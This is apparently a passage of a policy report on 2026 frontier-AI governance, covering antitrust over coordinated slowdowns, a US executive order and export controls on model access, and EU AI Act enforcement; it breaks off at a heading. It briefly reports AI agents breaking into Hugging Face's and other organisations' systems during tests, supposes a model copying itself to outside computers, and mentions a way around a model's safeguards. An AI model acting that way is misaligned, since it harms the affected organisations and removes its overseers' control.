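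On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies formed an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal. They say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down individually, and Fortune reports that they do not object to requests for regulation or an exemption.

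No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and four executives praising the same idea in public may not amount to one. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show harm, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 less than two months after the lawsuit began. Still, an illegal agreement need not be written or secret, and a successful antitrust plaintiff can recover three times their damages. The lawsuit may therefore make companies more cautious about discussing safety with each other, even if it fails.

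In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most respondents in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and were still working on replacements in July 2026, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

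Others also think that the companies do not need an antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing legal routes allow more joint safety work than the dispute suggests. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a proposed plan, although a favourable answer does not stop customers from suing. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead.

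The law also limits how companies could enforce a pause. If they fined each other for releasing models too early, the fines would look like cartel discipline, and a court would not enforce an illegal agreement. Even Amodei's waiver for "conversations" would not clearly permit such penalties. A dependable penalty would have to come from legislation, and Amodei has moved in that direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic already applies a version of the speed limit to itself.

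### Planning for when prevention fails

Mengesha's March 2026 paper is about what companies and governments would do if slowing down and other preventive measures failed to avert a disaster. Developers' safety policies set out when to add safeguards or withhold a model, but they contain little about how a laboratory, a cloud provider and a power company should respond together to an emergency. If a model copied itself to outside computers but failed to improve itself further, for example, the organisations involved would have to work out during the crisis who should act and how.

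Mengesha attributes this gap to incentives. Everyone benefits from good preparation, but the company that keeps staff on standby or restricts its product bears the cost. Companies also prefer to keep their plans vague, because a public commitment weakens their position with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder too. In experiments modelled on climate change, players who did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay stopped investing enough to avoid it, even though they wanted to cooperate.

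The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel with rotating members would write emergency scenarios. Laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and conflicts, and use drills and real incidents to improve the scenarios.

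Companies with good plans could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. A bond works like *F* in the two-company example, as long as someone can establish that the trigger was met.

Mengesha expects several problems. Companies might file impressive plans that they cannot carry out, or influence the choice of scenarios to avoid awkward ones. Officials might use the scenarios to expand their own powers, and everyone might mistake a filed plan for readiness. Mengesha answers the objection that nobody can guarantee compliance by arguing that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later. A first version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

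A group of laboratories could start such a scheme without state involvement, but they would have to tell competitors the conditions under which they would stop selling a model, which is close to the kind of exchange challenged in the subscribers' lawsuit. A public authority could compare the plans without showing them to rivals. This would reduce the legal risk, but it would also give companies less assurance about what the others would do.

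## The US government's role in deciding who gets frontier models

The US government began to influence who received AI companies' newest models months before the companies asked for permission to coordinate with each other. In June 2026 it created a voluntary review for the most capable models and used an export-control order to force Anthropic to withdraw two of them. It also persuaded OpenAI to limit another model to a short list of customers at first.

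The White House was involved before it had a formal procedure. In late April it opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, so either officials had changed their minds or the company went ahead without their support. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same day.

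### The terms of Executive Order 14409

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals with models that are unusually good at hacking. It defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

| Step | Who acts | Can a developer decline? |
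|---|---|---|
| Develop a classified test of hacking ability | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA, consulting other offices | No |
| Set the threshold and decide which models pass it | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | No |
| Give the government access for up to 30 days | The developer | Yes |
| Choose the trusted partners that get early access | The developer and the government together | Yes |

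The NSA is an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Read strictly, the order may only give the NSA's director the power to set the threshold, but the law firm Cooley interprets that power as also covering the designation of individual models (*AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, 2026).

Developers can decline the last two steps but not the label. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a policy group, complained that the NSA would apply "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored. In practice, the NSA can test a public model as any customer could, but it needs the developer's help to test an unreleased one, so a company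 that declines to take part may receive the label only after its model is on sale.

The order attaches no penalty to the label. It also directs CISA to help public agencies and small operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get covered models where appropriate. Company access programmes tend to miss these kinds of organisation.

### When the 30 days begin

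The text gives the government access to models for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Cooley and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, both follow this wording. News reports have often misdescribed the 30-day period. For example, AP's account, published in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), says the government vets models for up to 30 days before their public release.

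Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 31 March and to everybody on 30 April. Under the order, the government's access can begin on 1 March, 30 days before the first of these releases. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release, access would begin on 31 March, and officials would first see the model on the same day as the banks. Counting from the earlier release gives officials time to test the model before they help choose which organisations get early access.

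The order sets no waiting period between the partners' access and the public release, and no rule for what happens if officials find something alarming on the twenty-ninth day. An earlier draft, which the White House shelved, would have given the government 90 days, according to the Miami Herald.

Section 3 of the order, which sets up the review, says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use the review as a licensing system. But another clause preserves all their existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. If officials kept a model for 40 days or leaked its details, the developer would have to rely on another law or a contract.

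### The export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence for any foreign person's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter led Anthropic to switch off both models for all customers. The president had disclaimed any licensing requirement ten days earlier. According to press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, which exposed its hacking abilities.

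Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something the published rules may not restrict. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to chip companies to control their dealings with particular Chinese buyers. The Anthropic letter was much broader because it covered every foreign national.

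Some observers suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Officials also restricted OpenAI's new model later that month, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. However, they sent OpenAI a request, while Anthropic received a binding order.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's own foreign staff work with it again. Quartz (2026) reported that about 100 organisations regained access. Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though it had more safeguards. Officials could check a list of 100 Mythos users, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable. The reported weakness was also in the safeguards that were supposed to make Fable suitable for everyone.

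The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Ticong (2026) reported in *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* that the decision followed a government cyber review.

Opinions differ on whether the danger justified the shutdown. The Stanford security expert Alex Stamos, who had reviewed an analysis of the research behind the complaint, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for it. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that, beyond the 18 lost days, the episode gave foreign governments and companies a reason not to build on American AI, which the administration wants them to buy.

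### Whether export law covers access to a model

Commerce withdrew the letter before any court decided whether it was lawful. The question still matters because the department could send a similar letter to another company.

Mayer Brown sets out the two powers that the letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

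Both powers require an item that export law covers. If the letter treated the model as controlled technology, it was the first time Commerce had done so. An earlier AI export rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered model weights. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, such as the blueprint for an engine. The letter did not identify any other item whose development, production or use required Fable or Mythos.

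Remote access is a harder problem for the government. A customer in Toronto who used Fable 5 received its answers but not its weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives neither the underlying technology nor the source code. Cloud companies have widely relied on these opinions, and all three were still on the department's website at the end of June.

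Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce explicit power over remote access. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that the department does not yet have this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already holds.

The government may have a better argument based on the model's outputs. If Mythos writes a working exploit for someone abroad, the exploit has crossed the border, and export law might cover it. Mayer Brown mentions a similar, narrower reading of the letter, in which Commerce was concerned with offensive outputs and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. However, this would be a better justification for blocking certain requests than for banning all use, including help with a spreadsheet.

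The letter's worldwide scope is also difficult to defend. The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, but the letter required a licence for a Canadian hospital as well as for a Russian spy agency. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk from foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but describes a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, as unprecedented.

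Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to have the letter struck down, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. The suit was still pending when the letter was withdrawn on 30 June, which left the court little to rule on. Courts can sometimes rule on a withdrawn order if the government could easily repeat it, but no ruling in this case had surfaced by early December. The only known review of the decision was the administration's own.

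### The staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol

US officials limited access to a new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, without issuing an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

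A source told Axios that the government intervened because Sol had "Mythos-like" capability. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's own tests had put the model below "critical", the highest cyber threshold in the company's safety policy. The government was therefore more cautious than that threshold required.

Accounts differ on who chose the customers. Altman told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information cited in McNeal (2026), *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. OpenAI's public statement, quoted in Combs (2026), *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, was weaker. It described a preview, at the government's request, for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which does not necessarily mean that the government approved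 them. However, AP also described the roughly 20 customers as approved by the administration. OpenAI did not name them, so outsiders could not check why they had qualified.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer the center's questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light (*Scoop*, 2026), and the public launch followed two days later. A White House official rejected this description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

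The denial was legally correct, because nothing in the executive order obliged OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had good reason to fear what would happen if it refused. Less than two weeks before the request became public, Commerce had sent a letter that took a competitor's models off the market. Lutnick, who had signed that letter, spoke to Altman about GPT-5.6 on 24 June and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

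The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had warned in its analysis of the order that when most of an industry joins a voluntary arrangement, it tends to become expected practice, and companies that stay out may face informal pressure. OpenAI did not want the arrangement to become permanent, and called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

### Gold Eagle and the dispute over access lists

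The executive order also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House (2026) launched in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War work with companies to collect reports of flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first. They also coordinate scanning so that several organisations do not search the same code. Gold Eagle could reduce the backlog of unrepaired flaws that Project Glasswing left.

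On 17 July CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would have a second function. CNBC's sources said that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Quartz added that the companies would need Washington's approval before bringing partners into a launch. This would have given the government control over admission to both Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The White House again denied that it approved releases and described its dealings with the companies as voluntary.

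The official launch announcement mentions only work on software flaws. CNBC's anonymous sources are more believable because in June the government exempted a list of Mythos 5 users and reportedly approved the first customers for Sol. Their account fits less well with Anthropic's October rules, which involve the government only in the highest access tier. The administration may never have fully carried out the plan the sources described, or its influence over the other tiers may be informal.

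Under the executive order, developers and the government are to "collaborate" in selecting trusted partners, but the order has no rule for resolving disagreements. If a developer wants to give a foreign bank access and officials object, the order does not make their objection binding. The developer would have to judge whether the government might use some other power to enforce it.

### The unpublished August framework

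Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). On 4 August the White House took invited companies through the document, which it did not plan to publish (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The participants included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

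The companies had sent back changes to an earlier draft, but they could not scan or photograph the final version. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that they were essentially working from memory. A company that was not at the meeting had even less information when deciding whether to join.

Outsiders know about the contents mainly from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either of the last two terms. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. This could be a heavy burden for a developer that relies on its newest model for its own research. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out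 the review. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, which makes it more likely that the version they test is the one customers receive.

The framework exempts open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) separately reported the same exemption. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

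The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds alone. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after publication, so a review before release would be more valuable than it is for a closed model. But there are economic reasons for the exemption. American developers of open models compete with Chinese developers that would not submit to an NSA review, and could lose users if a review delayed their releases by a month. Concern about this competition grew in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model performed nearly as well as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat both on at least one independent benchmark.

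The framework was still incomplete in practice a month later, in September. Axios' sources said companies did not know how to start a review, who would have access to their models or which models counted. One source said the government's definition amounted to telling companies that they would know a frontier model when they were making one. A developer whose new model is somewhat better at hacking than its last must therefore choose between submitting it, which risks an unnecessary delay, and releasing it without review, which risks a dispute with the government.

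The final framework also had no procedure for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. The need for one had become clearer after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A review that starts 30 days before partners get a model may come too late for such accidents, which can happen while the developer is still testing the model.

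### How the autumn models came out

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). No public version of the framework or of the criteria for choosing trusted partners had surfaced by early December 2026. The main evidence of how the system works is therefore the way companies have released their models since August.

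OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing. Organisations in its Daybreak programme received the model first, and paying customers were due to get it within days. Only a small group of trusted testers had access to the most powerful cyber capabilities.

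Two months earlier, Sol had spent nearly two weeks in a limited preview at the government's request, even though it was below this threshold. Astra was above the threshold, but paying customers waited less time for it. OpenAI's safety overview covers the company's own protections and outside testing but does not mention government clearance. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, it directed applicants for Mythos to its own verification programmes.

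The government may have stepped back after June and left these release decisions to the companies. Or it may have reviewed the models privately under the new framework, found the safeguards adequate and let the releases go ahead on schedule. Because the framework is confidential, a successful review might never become public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government cleared the autumn models, or whether it is still checking new models at all.

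### How much secrecy the security case justifies

The US government has good reason to classify the benchmark itself. A published test of hacking ability could reveal to foreign intelligence services which attacks the government fears most, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. The NSA holds classified information about real attacks, which companies and civilian agencies lack. The Congressional Research Service compares the system to the oversight of other technologies with civilian and military uses, and notes that early access may help agencies detect weaknesses or potential abuse sooner.

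That argument does not extend to the procedure, since it would hardly help an attacker to know which office reviews a model, how a hospital can become a trusted partner or where a developer can dispute a mistake. Yet these rules are secret too. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public will not learn the criteria, the companies covered, the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any result. The administration also told CAISI, a civilian testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implement the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

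Another criticism is that the NSA helps to write the test and its director decides the result, with no outside body to hear an appeal. Ropes & Gray points out that the criteria are also set without the public consultation that usually accompanies federal standards. A developer would struggle to challenge the label in court, since the label has no direct legal effect and the order creates no enforceable rights.

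The NSA may also want to use the models it assesses. The Congressional Research Service notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. This gives the agency a reason to seek early access whether or not a model threatens the public. The framework reportedly uses officials from several agencies, which could limit the NSA's influence but could also make it harder to establish who was responsible for a bad decision.

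Foreign developers have a particular reason to stay away, because handing an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency could cause trouble with their own governments, as Ropes & Gray warns. Models from outside the United States are thus likely to escape the review, along with open models and those of any American company that declines. The Congressional Research Service also warns that concentrating model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

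Smaller AI companies complain that the secrecy favours large ones. Critics cited by Nolan (2026) fear that Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Companies that have seen the rules can plan their releases around them. However, the large companies also carry most of the burden, since the review seems to leave out companies with less advanced models. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, lost weeks of sales in June.

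The advantage is probably larger among customers. A security firm on the trusted-partner list can use a new model to find flaws while its competitors wait, and may win their clients. Because the selection criteria are secret, a rejected firm cannot tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked contacts in Washington. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected in June that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" without a law or any oversight.

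Several proposed remedies would leave the test itself classified. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the White House to publish the framework, according to Stan. After the June letter, Just Security suggested that Commerce issue public guidance on the threat, the steps to resolve it and the likelihood of similar restrictions on other models. Mayer Brown describes a more formal option, in which Commerce would add models with specified technical characteristics to a temporary category on its public control list. Developers would then know in advance when they needed a licence, but Commerce would still have to show that remote access is an export.

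Only Congress can settle that question, by changing the statute. The Congressional Research Service suggests legislators also consider whether review should remain voluntary. The pending Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers security testing of frontier models. A mandatory system would give officials more power over releases than the executive order does, but a statute could require them to explain their decisions and let companies appeal.

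## Regulatory risk tiers in the European Union and three US states

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI into tiers and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones. It already sets mandatory rules for frontier models, with published criteria, large fines and a court that can overturn those fines. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws for the largest developers. None of these laws requires a company to get official permission before releasing a model. The company must assess the dangers itself and keep records, and a regulator can step in later.

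### The two sets of tiers in the AI Act

The first set of tiers covers uses of AI. The Act bans a few practices, such as systems that manipulate people in harmful ways or score them unfairly. It allows high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or helping to run a power grid, but the companies involved must manage the risks, keep records and let people oversee the system. For a third group of uses, companies have only transparency duties, such as telling chatbot users that they are dealing with a machine. Most other uses, such as spam filters, carry no special duties.

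The second set is for general-purpose models, which do not fit the first because each has many uses, from writing a poem or a job advert to writing a computer virus. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* puts the lower limit for models that can generate language at 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of training). Every provider of a model above that limit must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of systemic-risk models, the most capable ones, have further duties.

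Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If a recruitment firm uses OpenAI's model to build a tool that ranks CVs, OpenAI is responsible for the model and the firm is responsible for the high-risk system.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give businesses more time. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The amendments also ban AI tools that create sexual images of children or of identifiable people without their consent.

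The EU did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. Another amendment expanded the role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models. The office now also supervises certain systems that providers build on their own models, as well as AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. Supervision of the biggest AI products is therefore more centralised in Brussels, while national authorities still supervise most other AI systems.

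### How a model enters the systemic-risk tier

A model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The July 2026 amendments did not change this threshold.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to report itself within two weeks of the day the model meets the condition, or of the day the developer knows that it will. A company planning a very large training run usually knows the total compute in advance, so the duty can begin before the model exists.

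With the notification, the developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the argument must rest on what the model can do. A developer might show, for example, that a very large model trained only on weather records and captions performs poorly at everything else. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the tier.

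The Commission can also put a smaller model in the tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's abilities and the number of people who use it. Under one criterion, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a large effect on the market. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and it can challenge the designation in the EU's courts.

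Providers of systemic-risk models have four additional duties, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attackers. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the lower tier's paperwork but not from these duties. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

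### The code of practice

The four duties are broad and leave unclear how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models.

Companies that sign the safety chapter write a framework for managing four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They give the AI Office a report on each new model by the time they release it, and usually bring in outside evaluators. The code sets deadlines for the first report of an incident, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

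Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act, which would take similar work. The code is therefore a focal standard backed by law. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

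The code standardises the process more than the result, since each signatory still defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable, giving its reasons.

### Working out a model's training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The number of parameters is the number of weights in the model. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it, which gives the 6.

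Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is 3.6 times the EU's threshold, so the developer must notify the Commission. This hypothetical model resembles Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, which Meta reported training with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Now take a model with 40 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens. Many newer models are divided into parts and use only some of them for each token, so the formula counts just the active parameters:

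6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This model falls below the threshold, although it was trained on twice as much text. But the law counts cumulative compute, so if the developer then uses more than 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP for further training, for example to improve the model's reasoning, the total passes 10^25 FLOP and the presumption applies.

### What a compute threshold misses

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. The classified US threshold depends on what a model can do, which nobody knows for certain until they can test it. However, compute is only a rough guide to danger, and it has become less reliable as developers have learned to get more capability from less compute.

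DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold, yet it competed with some of the best closed models of its time. Distillation makes it even easier for capable models to fall below the threshold, because it can pass on some of a stronger model's skill using a fraction of the compute.

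The threshold also does not account for what happens after training. A model may solve harder problems if it has longer to reason, or if the user gives it a web browser and runs a thousand copies at once. None of this adds to its training compute. The European Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when officials consider designating it, so the law can cover some of these cases. However, officials must first notice the model and justify designating it, whereas a developer whose model is above the threshold must report it.

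Covering too many models is a less serious error than covering too few. As training gets cheaper, the 10^25 FLOP threshold will cover more models that are far from the frontier, and their developers will have to do paperwork or argue for an exception. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold as needed to keep up with the technology. Raising it would spare these developers but would also exclude more models like DeepSeek-V3.

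### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission still prefers to begin with technical discussions. If these are not enough, it can use four powers:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to request API access and even source code.
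3. It can tell a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it, under the European Commission's *Article 93*.
4. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. It could in theory avoid the law, but only by leaving the EU and losing one of the world's largest markets.

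Companies have more protection under the EU rules than under the secret American framework. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the company and hear its response before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Recalling an open-weight model would achieve little if people had already downloaded it.

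The powers mattered before they took effect. In May, European officials were worried about Mythos and had no access to it. A Commission spokesperson said the powers would be used to ensure access "if needed" once enforcement started, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI had already given the Commission access to one of its own new models.

The AI Office may have too few people to use its powers often. A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, argued that the office should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models.

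American pressure also constrains enforcement. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Most of the companies in the systemic-risk tier are American, so any large fine under the AI Act could start a trade dispute.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

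The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests came a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during tests.

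By mid-October, the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient in its view, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

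On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not announced a formal investigation by 6 December.

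### Whether research testing is exempt

The two companies could plausibly argue that the Act did not apply, because their agents escaped during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. MLex (2026) describes a separate provision that exempts research, testing and development more generally. Some lawmakers and lawyers told MLex that the EU may have to change the law to cover such accidents.

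Two provisions of the Act count against this defence, because they would make little sense if the Act did not apply to a model before its release. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The two-week notification rule also covers models still in training.

Some of the models may also have been on the market. Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had released Sol to the public on 9 July, 12 days before it disclosed the attack. The date of the attack matters because it is hard to call a model a prototype once customers are using it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

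The Act may cover even a model that a company never releases, as Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The Act's introductory text supports this, since it treats a model as on the market if the company's internal use of it is essential to a service the company sells. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for its chatbot might meet that test.

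The exemption is therefore strongest for a laboratory that trains a model, tests it and sells nothing. It is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already sell systemic-risk models and have to manage the risks of developing them. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested a similar approach, in which the Commission would treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Such a case would concern the companies' precautions, while any claim for the break-ins themselves would fall under other laws.

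### California, New York and Illinois

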